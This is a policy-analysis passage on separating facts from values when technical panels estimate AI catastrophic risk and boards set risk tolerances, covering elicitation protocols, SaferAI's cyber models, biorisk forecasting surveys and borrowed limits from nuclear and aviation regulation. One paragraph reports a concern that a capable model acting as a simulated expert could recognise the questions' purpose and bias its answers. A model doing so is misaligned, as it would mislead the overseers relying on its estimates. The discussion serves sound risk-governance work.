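Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, proposes that experts deal with these remaining choices by weakening any claim they cannot establish until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. They can give a range instead of a figure, report the result under each of several models, or make the claim conditional on an assumption. For Betz, the hedged claim should be as secure as the facts policymakers already take for granted, such as that plutonium is toxic, so that no one needs to weigh any remaining uncertainty.

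For the uplift trial, a panel following Betz could write: "If the borderline attempts count as successes, the chance that the uplift is at least 5 points is 66% under one starting assumption and 35% under the other." Experts with different politics could all accept that statement. The board would then have to decide how cautious to be when the evidence does not settle whether the chance exceeds the board's limit.

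Betz models this on the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance describes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to one for which scientists can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a form of statement for each. As Betz reads it, experts who cannot agree on a probability should give a range of outcomes instead, and if they cannot agree on a range, an order of magnitude.

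Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgment. Betz accepts that this is true of many such statements but not all, because an expert can always make a weaker statement instead. Weaker statements are less informative, though. "It is possible that this model provides substantial uplift" is about as secure as a claim can be, but it is true of almost any model a company would bother to test, so it doesn't help a board choose between them.

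The case for hedging is probably strongest when the audience disagrees about values. *To hedge or not to hedge* defends hedging where the unhedged claim would depend on evaluative standards that are not widely shared. Standards for biological risk are not widely shared, since a vaccine researcher and a security official may disagree sharply about how much a false alarm matters.

### Fitting a belief into a reporting scale

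Experts often have little say over the form of their report. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion using a more general assumption about how advisers must communicate. The argument requires only that advisers convert their beliefs into some set of standard categories, not that they give a flat yes or no, because any such conversion can err in either direction and the errors have different consequences.

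In the IPCC's vocabulary, for example, "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. The distribution panel's 66% is on the boundary between the two, so the panel would have to pick a term, and it might reasonably pick the one that would do less damage if wrong. The scale would also give a 35% chance and a 65% chance the same label, even though a board with a 40% limit would treat them differently.

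Publishing the number avoids most of this. Rounding 66.1% to 66% is a conversion too, but no sensible decision depends on the difference. Steele's argument is stronger when the experts' beliefs are vague. A panelist who thinks the chance is "maybe a half, maybe less" has to turn that into something publishable, and neither the trial nor probability theory determines what to publish.

Blessenohl and Sarikaya (2022), in *Science advice*, compare three norms for advisers. Advisers could say only what they are highly confident of, which is roughly Betz's position. They could say whatever they expect to lead to the best policy, a view Blessenohl and Sarikaya associate with Steele. Or they could say whatever will make the policymaker's own beliefs most accurate, the option Blessenohl and Sarikaya explore. Suppose the board tends to hear "66%" as "unproven". An adviser following the second norm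 might exaggerate the figure to get safeguards in place, which would take the decision away from the board. An adviser following the third would look for wording that left the board about 66% confident. Blessenohl and Sarikaya acknowledge that their norm seems to require lying when a lie would produce the most accurate beliefs.

When panels inform risk thresholds, the policy norm is the one to exclude, because a board cannot apply its own risk tolerance if the panel has already adjusted the estimate to produce the result the panel wants.

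### Whether risk assessment escapes the argument

Brian MacGillivray, who writes about risk regulation, argues in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019) that philosophers have misdescribed the work of risk assessors, who mostly estimate how large a risk is and seldom need to declare a hypothesis true or false. Regulation used to rely on absolute rules. For example, the Delaney Clause, a US rule on food additives, treated an additive as unsafe if it caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. The rule became unworkable once chemists found that food contained many more carcinogens than expected, some far more potent than others. Regulators now generally ask how large a risk is and what it would cost to reduce.

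MacGillivray thinks assessors should handle uncertain choices with formal methods. They can run several models, vary the inputs and pass the results to a separate decision analysis where values are explicit. MacGillivray answers Rudner's regress by pointing out that uncertainty about a probability reduces to a single probability. A panel that gave equal weight to its 66% and 35% figures would report about 50%, and could add how much it expected that figure to change with more data. MacGillivray accepts that choosing which risks to study and how to frame them would still involve values.

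Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that assessors who use formal methods still have to make choices. An assessor who uses many models has to decide which ones, how many, and how to weight them. In the example, somebody chose equal weights. Assessors also have to decide which data to admit as evidence, for instance whether to count an older trial with a weaker model. All of these choices involve a tradeoff between being informative and being reliable, which MacGillivray wants assessors to pursue together. Assessors have to say more to be informative, but this makes them less reliable, and no formula determines the right balance.

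One of the choices they mention is when to stop gathering evidence. Suppose the company doubles the trial and the success rates stay the same, so that 34 of 200 succeed with the model and 20 of 200 without it. The 95% interval for the difference now runs from just above zero to about 14 points, and the verdict panel changes its answer from no to yes. Under the distribution panel's original assumption, the probability that the model raises the success rate by at least 5 points rises only from 66% to 72%. That panel's report is much less sensitive to the stopping point, but someone still has to decide whether the extra evidence justifies months in which the company either withholds a model that may be harmless or sells one that may be dangerous.

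The table shows who makes each choice under the two arrangements.

| Choice | With a verdict panel | With a distribution panel |
|---|---|---|
| Where "substantial" begins | The panel | The board |
| How sure to be before acting | The panel, often by convention | The board |
| Whether borderline attempts count as successes | The graders | The graders, but the panel can report both counts |
| What to assume before the trial | The panel, often without stating it | The panel, but it can report several assumptions |
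| Which models and data to include | The panel | The panel, but it can list what it left out |
| When to stop testing | The panel or the company | The same, unless the board sets the size of the trial in advance |

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. MacGillivray notes that regulators often have rules telling assessors which model or statistical level to use, and considers it more sensible to make institutions, rather than individual analysts, responsible for weighing errors. Hicks and colleagues also want institutions to support these choices. They compare the task to research on human subjects, where informed consent is sometimes hard to apply, but universities kept the principle and responded with training and review boards. They add that scientists need not use their own values in an assessment and can work with values that the public or its representatives have endorsed.

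### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Hilary Putnam's objection to separating facts from values concerns language, so experts cannot answer it by giving probabilities or hedging. As Betz summarizes it, factual and normative statements are interwoven because of *thick concepts*, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for ideas that both describe and evaluate something. For example, calling an act "cruel" partly describes what happened and also condemns it. "Severe" works similarly in a threshold, because it indicates roughly how large a harm is and implies that people ought to prevent it. MacGillivray notes that critics have made the same point about "risk" itself.

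A regulator can replace an evaluative word with a numerical threshold, such as "at least 5 percentage points". A panel can then apply the threshold without deciding whether 5 points is a lot. The person who writes the question makes that value judgment instead, when choosing the number.

A fixed measure never perfectly replaces a thick word, because people who use the word can recognize new cases that the measure misses. Suppose the board defines a severe cyberattack as one that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion. An attack that exposed the medical records of an entire country might do neither, and many people would still call it severe. If the panel counts it anyway, it is making the value judgment itself, but if it sticks to the measure, it leaves out a harm that the board would have wanted to include. The panel would do better to apply the measure as written and report the case separately,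 so that the board can revise the definition.

Putnam rejected a fact/value dichotomy but still thought that facts and values differ. Winsberg opens with Putnam's complaint that people mistake this rejection for a denial of any difference. Separating the job of reporting facts from that of making value choices requires only that facts and values differ, and that people can tell them apart well enough in the cases that matter.

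### How much separation survives

Winsberg doubts that experts can separate facts from values in practice. For example, someone might ask an expert whether they can cross a road before a truck arrives. To say yes or no, the expert has to combine a judgment about the truck's speed with a view of how bad it would be to be hit and how much the crossing matters. Experts often cannot tell afterward how much each contributed to their answer. Winsberg concludes that the values in a piece of science are too numerous and too entangled with experts' beliefs for scientists and policymakers to "package" them and hand them to each other. Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard have suggested elsewhere that scientists may need to directly involve the people affected in choosing methods.

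This is a good reason to distrust any panel that claims to have listed all its value choices, but it is less damaging to a panel with a narrower aim. The pedestrian's expert could say that the truck will arrive in about six seconds, give or take two, and leave the pedestrian to decide whether to cross. The estimate would still reflect some judgment about which errors to guard against, but the pedestrian would no longer depend on the expert's view of what the crossing was worth. Similarly, the board in the uplift trial does not need a full list of the panel's values if it knows about the choices that could change its decision. Here, those are the starting assumption and the grading of four borderline attempts. The panel will still miss any choice that none of its members thinks to question.

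A separation of roles and questions therefore survives the philosophers' objections. The panel's estimate still contains value choices, but fewer of them, and outsiders can inspect more of those that remain. If the Environmental Protection Agency had stated the estimated risk and the standard of proof separately in its 1981 assessments of formaldehyde, a reader in September could have seen which of the two had changed since May.

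## Asking the technical panel for the estimate

A board needs the panel's estimate as probabilities or quantities so that it can apply its own risk tolerance. Giving these figures also leaves the panel fewer value choices than giving a verdict does. There is little data on most severe AI risks, so panels rely on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of obtaining such figures from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Two groups have applied it to AI in some detail. SaferAI built models of cyber risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about biological risk.

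### Rewriting a bad question

Suppose a regulator asks a panel, "Is this model dangerously capable?" The experts have to make a value judgment about what counts as dangerous, and the question doesn't specify a harm, period or baseline. They can also only answer yes or no, so a cautious expert may say yes about a model that is probably harmless, adding a safety margin that the regulator can't see.

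The regulator could ask this instead:

> "Suppose a developer releases a model with safeguards S on 1 January 2028, and the model can solve every task on test T up to task 30. What is the probability that a human-caused epidemic starting in 2028 kills more than 100,000 people within a year? Give your best estimate and do not adjust it for caution. Then answer again, supposing that the developer does not release the model."

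An outsider should be able to check afterwards whether the event happened. That requires an agreed source for the death count and a rule for outbreaks whose origin is still disputed.

Instructions can also push experts' estimates in one direction without using an evaluative word. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions that the SaferAI team gave to language models acting as experts. The team told the models to allow for AI errors, which "make failure MORE likely". This is reasonable, but the instructions don't spell out how AI help makes success more likely, so they may lower the estimates.

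### Splitting the path to harm into steps

Few people can say how much damage AI-assisted ransomware will do next year, but some know how often attackers get past a small company's antivirus software. SaferAI therefore splits expected harm more finely than Anterola and colleagues do, estimating separately the number of attackers and how many attempts each makes in a year. It also divides the chance of success into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. The probability for each step is the chance that it succeeds if the earlier steps did.

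The figures in this example are invented:

| Quantity | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 50 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of then running malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then gaining administrator control | 70% | 75% |
| Chance of then encrypting the victim's data | 50% | 60% |
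| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Expected harm per year | $70 million | $243 million |

No input rises by more than a quarter, but together the increases more than triple the expected harm. An expert who looked at each change separately might call each one minor.

SaferAI generally keeps splitting a step until an expert can estimate it. It leaves out steps an attack doesn't need, and it tries not to count the same obstacle twice.

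### Tying each answer to a level of capability

The panel gives each number once for each of about five levels of AI ability. SaferAI defines the levels by tasks from Cybench, a benchmark (standard set of test tasks) made up of security puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses real software flaws. For each level, experts imagine a model that can reliably solve a particular task and anything easier, but mostly fails at anything harder. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain type of malware.

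Joining the answers produces a *risk curve*, the estimated risk at each level of capability. The panel can draw the curve without knowing which company's model is under review, and the regulator can reuse it when a stronger model appears. But the test limits how useful the curve is. Two models with the same score may differ in ways that matter to an attacker, and the curve ends once models can solve every task on the test.

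### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI collected its human estimates with the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, recommend it for conservation and natural resource management, where expert judgments remain largely informal. It works as follows:

1. Each expert studies the same background material and privately estimates every quantity, with written reasons.
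2. The group discusses the results, and a facilitator directs attention to the largest disagreements.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate. Nobody has to change their mind, and the group does not have to agree.
4. The analysts combine the second estimates.

For every quantity, the expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
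3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The questions are meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. The fourth question also makes experts' ranges comparable. Suppose two experts both give a best guess of 20% and a range of 10% to 30%, but one is 60% confident in the range and the other is 90% confident. A simple correction is to stretch the first expert's range by 90/60, to between 5% and 35%, so that both ranges are at 90% confidence.

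The written reasons help keep value judgments out of the estimate. If an expert defends a high figure by saying that society shouldn't take chances, the facilitator can point out that this is a reason to tolerate less risk and ask for a figure that doesn't depend on it. If the discussion shows that two experts counted different things as a success, the regulator has to settle the definition before the second round.

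*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on natural resource questions and found that pooled estimates were almost always better than those of individuals. Discussion helped remove ambiguous wording and improved the estimates further. This is good evidence for the procedure, but it comes from a field where answers are easier to obtain than they are for AI catastrophes. The protocol is also designed for "questions about facts", as a blog post about it, *Who to Trust?*, calls them. It does not test whether a question is factual, so someone has to check the wording first.

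SaferAI's simulation pools the answers by picking one expert at random, drawing all the inputs from that expert's estimates, calculating the harm and repeating the process many times. This keeps each expert's assumptions together. It also gives every expert equal weight, so the average result behaves like the arithmetic mean. Because the pooling rule is a choice, the panel should publish each expert's curve anonymously so that the board can apply its own rule.

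### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The fullest application so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on one of them, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so the team used language models in place of experts for the other kinds of attack.

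In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised expected harm compared with having no AI. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more when the AI was assumed to be more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify which inputs they dispute.

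The pattern of disagreement fits a broader review of expert judgment. Rae and Alexander (2017) conclude in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that experts on safety plausibly deserve special trust only about local causal mechanisms that they understand well. This covers whether an attacker can run malicious code on an office computer, but not how many new criminals AI will attract, which can affect the total just as much.

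The SaferAI team also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad figures. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the process works, but they used only one reviewer and had warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The objections were also mild. When the team raised one probability from 50% to 85%, the reviewer called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested about 60%.

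### The 2025 study of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the overall risk directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The event was a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and participants estimated its probability in 2028. They then revised the estimate under various assumptions, including thirteen about what AI could do. These are some of the experts' medians, as the Forecasting Research Institute summarizes them:

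| Assumption | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty on sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Because the panel estimated the risk both with and without them, a regulator could judge, without asking the panel for its opinion, whether the remaining 0.4% risk was acceptable.

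The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% only approximates the harm caused by the capability. The 0.3% forecast already includes some AI progress that the experts expected. An expert who imagines AI matching top virologists by early 2026 may also infer that AI is advancing quickly in general, and raise the estimate for that reason. Asking about the same world with and without the release of one model, as in the rewritten question, would come closer to measuring marginal risk.

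Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The conditional estimates were still usable because they did not depend on when the capability arrived. A panel that had given only a forecast for 2028 would have combined its view of the danger with a badly mistaken view of the timing.

The institute later checked forecasts against a laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict how many novices would complete three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The table gives the median forecasts and the results.

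| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst, despite knowing the most about laboratory work. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this result is only weak evidence for replacing specialists with forecasters and a better reason to include both.

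The same forecasters produced a simple risk curve. They put the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded in a repeat of the trial, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Individual forecasts varied widely around the median. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The forecasts moved closer together after participants saw the trial's results and each other's answers.

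The two surveys' results are hard to reconcile. The first panel's median implied a risk of about 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. The second panel answered after o3 had done so, yet its median was still 0.3%, even though its broader definition of an outbreak also covered $1 trillion in damage. The panels differed, and some members of the second may not have known about o3's result, which could explain the gap. But people may also react more strongly to a capability they are asked to imagine than to one that already exists, so a regulator should repeat the questions once AI has the capability.

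### Narrow questions or one overall estimate

SaferAI has publicly debated the merits of narrow questions with a critic who thought that asking experts directly about total damage would be more accurate. The critic argued that multiplying the estimates for each step misses important reactions. If attacks become very profitable, there may be many more of them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defense. An expert who estimates the total can take both into account.

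The authors replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that breaking the estimate into steps shows where the risk comes from, which a single total does not. They also worried that experts asked for a total would imagine different scenarios without realizing it. But they conceded that combining the steps might introduce as much error as the narrow questions remove.

They also said that narrow questions make consensus easier, which the critic considered a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. Organizers hide that disagreement if they use only the experts' answers about the steps and combine them with a model they chose themselves.

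The critic is probably right, and the easiest remedy is to ask the panel for both estimates of the steps and a direct estimate of the total. If the steps imply $243 million and the direct estimate is $100 million, the experts can try to explain the gap. They may have expected companies to improve their defenses, in which case the analysts can add that to the model. If nobody can explain the gap, the panel should report both figures.

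### Keeping the assessors from seeing the total

Narrow questions also make it harder for an expert to steer the result. In the ransomware example, suppose the limit is $200 million a year. A panel that sees the total of $243 million could bring it down to $196 million by lowering each of the seven inputs by 3%. Each change would be well within the experts' uncertainty, so no reviewer could call it unreasonable.

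A regulator could prevent this by giving each step to different assessors and letting only an analyst see the total. SaferAI instead kept one group for all the steps, because experts found it useful to have estimated the other parts of the model. Separate assessors may also picture different attacks, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen. A detailed written scenario would reduce that problem, but separate groups would still need more people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and such people are scarce.

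A cheaper compromise is to keep one panel but withhold the combined result, and if possible the limit, until the second estimates are final. This works less well when the limit is public, because experts can multiply the estimates themselves and compare the result with the limit.

### Language models as simulated experts

Language models could make blind assessment much cheaper, because a fresh copy can estimate one step without seeing the others. SaferAI gave a model five detailed expert profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defenses by attacking them, and averaged the five answers. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities closely followed those of the human panel. But their estimates of AI's effect on quantities were often much lower than the humans', and the simulated experts expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI.

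If a board bases its safety margin on the width of the panel's ranges, ranges that are too narrow will make the margin too small. Five profiles of one model share the same training and may share the same mistakes, so they are not five independent experts. SaferAI's simulated experts gave similar answers whether SaferAI described an AI system's ability by its Cybench or its BountyBench score, but this consistency does not show that the answers were right.

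Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, raise the further problem of circularity, since the tool that estimates the risk is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might recognize what the questions are for and bias its answers. They add that policymakers may distrust simulated experts even when they forecast as well as people. These are good reasons to use simulated experts alongside a human panel, for instance to find steps that deserve more human attention, and to show their estimates separately.

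### When a single probability claims too much

Even a careful panel may have too little evidence to justify a figure like 0.3%. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star and that as many as four could. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble those you have seen, the probability of rolling a star is one in three.

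Lohn calls the first figure *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the second *Plausibility*, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Here Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap between them reflects ignorance. The method belongs to a family often called *imprecise probabilities*, which let experts avoid committing to one number. A simpler method in this family lets an expert say that a risk lies "between 0.1% and 2%".

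The same probability can describe very different states of knowledge. In Lohn's example, an expert who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 25% might have 25% support for it and 75% against. Another expert with the same estimate might have 0.1% support for it, 0.3% against and no idea about the rest. Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

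Combining several experts' answers is harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. An analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will occur, and then how to handle conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule sets the conflicting part aside and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule treats the conflicting part as ignorance.

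| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

The two extra questions would settle how to treat the remainder, but the choice of rule would still matter. Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but members of an AI panel will mostly have read the same test results. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends a different method that is closer to averaging. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that nobody knows whether experts judge Belief and Plausibility more accurately than probability.

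Converting the answers back into a probability can also go wrong. Lohn's formula divides the evidence for an event by the total evidence for and against it. If an expert reports 1% support for a catastrophe, none against it and 99% ignorance, the formula therefore gives a probability of 100%. The two extra questions seem more useful than the formula. A panel can report its probability alongside the strength of the evidence on each side and leave the board to decide how to act on weak evidence.

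### What the risk curve leaves out

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, list several weaknesses of current risk models. Their criticism carries some weight because the group includes Lohn and members of the SaferAI team.

Most models assume their inputs are independent. Suppose two steps of an attack each succeed half the time. If they are independent, both succeed in 25% of attempts, but if skilled attackers always manage both and unskilled ones neither, both succeed in 50%. Analysts could estimate how each pair of inputs is related, but five inputs have 10 pairs and ten have 45, so the extra estimates soon become a burden. Most models also hold defenses fixed, although companies respond to attacks and attackers respond in turn. Adding detail can make a model look more accurate than its data justify.

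Nobody can test these models against the catastrophes they describe, because none has happened. Analysts can still vary the inputs and compare several models, as MacGillivray recommends. SaferAI hopes to register predictions before future uplift trials, which would test some of the models' steps.

Incomplete coverage is the weakness that matters most for a threshold. A panel can model only some of the ways AI might cause harm, so the workshop's participants suggested that many current models may in effect give lower bounds. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably underestimates risk where rare, extreme events account for much of the harm. If a panel's nine scenarios add up to $800 million a year and the limit is $1 billion, the panel has not shown that the total risk is within the limit. It should give the $800 million with its range, list the scenarios it left out and say how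 much risk it thinks they might add.

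## Asking for the tolerance

A regulator with a panel's risk curve still needs a limit to compare it with. Asking a legislature or company board how much risk is acceptable is unlikely to produce one. Many people would say "none", which would prevent companies from releasing anything, or "as little as possible", which would leave them not knowing when they had done enough. A usable answer is a number, or a comparison between outcomes from which analysts can calculate one.

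### Deciding what the limit covers

The limit has to use the same harm, severity, period, population and baseline as the panel's estimate, or nobody can compare the two.

Whether a risk appears to have risen or fallen can depend on the unit used to measure it. The National Academies Press' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* gives an example from coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal, but deaths per employee rose slightly, because machines let fewer miners dig the same amount. Mining became safer for a country that needed a certain amount of coal, but slightly more dangerous for each miner. Similarly, if an AI model's users multiply by ten while the harm per user halves, the total harm is five times as high.

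Koessler and colleagues add several points about scope:

- **Number of harms.** US regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A body that sets separate AI limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control should likewise check what they add up to.
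- **Causation.** A limit might cover harm from people who misuse a model but leave out indirect effects, such as lost jobs.
- **Period.** Twelve months suits a company's business cycle, but someone building a biological weapon may need several years.
- **Absolute amounts.** A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a limit on marginal risk should not be a percentage increase.

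### Risks that people already accept

Koessler and colleagues identify three routes to a number: looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, took the first route when it set limits for nuclear power. It observed that few large groups of workers faced a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000, and treated that as the most a worker should have to bear. It set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000, which was then about the average risk of dying on the roads. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended this approach to other industries. It describes such risks as imposed on the public "in the wider interest of society".

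This approach assumes that people know what risks they run and accept them freely in return for something, but a miner may have had no safer job available. It also assumes that people would accept other risks of the same size. The National Academies Press chapter lists qualities that make one risk more worrying than another of the same size, including lack of choice, lack of personal control, dread and the chance that many people die together. Driving has few of these qualities, while an AI-assisted epidemic would have all of them.

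### Limits from other industries

Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and find that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in all four. The table also includes limits from *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a 2026 draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The final version is due in December 2026, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

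| What the limit covers | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
| US nuclear: damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| US nuclear: a large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| UK nuclear: death of a given member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | ONR |
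| UK major industrial site: an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | HSE |
| UK nuclear site: accidents that kill 100 or more | Upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, lower limit of 1 in 10 million | ONR |
| Various industries and countries: an event that kills 1,000 | Acceptable level from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year | Koessler and colleagues |

Anyone who borrows a limit must also borrow its unit. HSE and ONR state the UK limits for individuals as one person's yearly chance of death, but Koessler and colleagues give them per plant-year. Aviation's limit is harder to transfer because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If a regulator allowed one catastrophe per billion queries, a model that answered a billion queries a day could cause one every day and still meet the limit.

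The limits for events that kill 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000. Britain's limit of 1 in a million covers the transport of dangerous substances, while Switzerland's 1 in 100 billion covers fixed installations and tunnels. These differences in scope may explain some of the gap, but a regulator could still find a precedent for almost any limit it wanted.

A borrowed limit may also have a narrower basis than its wide use suggests. HSE derived its limit for accidents that kill 50 or more from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames. After safety improvements there, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam.

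Some borrowed limits would be very strict for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median estimate of the yearly risk of a major epidemic rose from 0.3% to 0.4% if AI could help novices make influenza virus, even with safeguards. That increase of 1 in 1,000 is a hundred times ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100. The increase is only a rough measure of the risk AI adds, and ONR's limit applies to one site rather than a whole industry. Still, a regulator that started from ONR's figure would have to either demand much stronger safeguards or explain why the limit should apply to a nuclear plant but not to AI.

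### Weighing costs and benefits

Few regulators have derived a limit from a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Koessler and colleagues describe an exception in shipping. Regulators there calculated aviation's benefit per death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record.

In an invented example, aviation earns $2 billion for every death, so an AI company with annual revenue of $50 billion would be allowed to cause 25 deaths a year. The method assumes that revenue measures what society gains, but a scientific discovery may be worth far more than a company earns from it. Revenue also doesn't show whether the people who die are among those who benefit.

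Koessler and colleagues think AI may need cost-benefit analysis anyway, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits. Ziosi and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and note that it works poorly for harms that nobody can quantify. Its main advantage is probably that it requires the body to address three trade-offs that the other two routes leave implicit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of reducing a risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain.

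On the first trade-off, regulators often say that no benefit can excuse an unacceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues take this to apply only when someone uses a limit, since regulators should always consider benefits when setting one. If benefits also counted when the limit was used, each company could argue that its product was valuable enough to deserve an exception.

### Two limits with a zone between them

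Many industries set two limits on risk to account for the burden of reducing it. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below the lower one, regulators usually ask for nothing more. In between, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, weighs the reduction in risk against the "sacrifice" in money, time or trouble. The company must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and it cannot use a lack of money as an excuse.

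Suppose a model adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or one expected death a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that risk. If the body values preventing a death at $10 million, the safeguard is worth $5 million a year and costs four times as much. The company must adopt it if "grossly disproportionate" starts at ten times the benefit, but not if it starts at three times. The body therefore has to supply this multiplier as well as the two limits.

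The multiplier may affect more decisions than the upper limit. HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Most of the argument is therefore about how much further to reduce risks that are already within the limit.

When nobody defines the multiplier, companies and regulators can pursue ever lower risks at disproportionate cost. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a British government review by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, says this sometimes happens under ALARP. It attributes the problem partly to a lack of clear direction about which risks are tolerable and what counts as proportionate. The government told Parliament in March 2026 that an independent panel would review the framework. According to Reed Smith's *UK government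 issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, the government also plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

### Asking for the loss ratio

Koessler and colleagues describe the third trade-off, caution, as a choice about the ratio of misses to false alarms. A facilitator can approach it by asking for the *loss ratio*, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. They might ask, "How many needless six-month delays of a safe model would be as bad as one release of a dangerous model?"

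The board needs a description of both outcomes, which the panel can provide. A dangerous release might add a 1 in 100 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or 1,000 expected deaths. A delay might hold back medical research and cost customers a given amount. Without these details, one board member might imagine that a catastrophe is certain and another that it is only a remote possibility.

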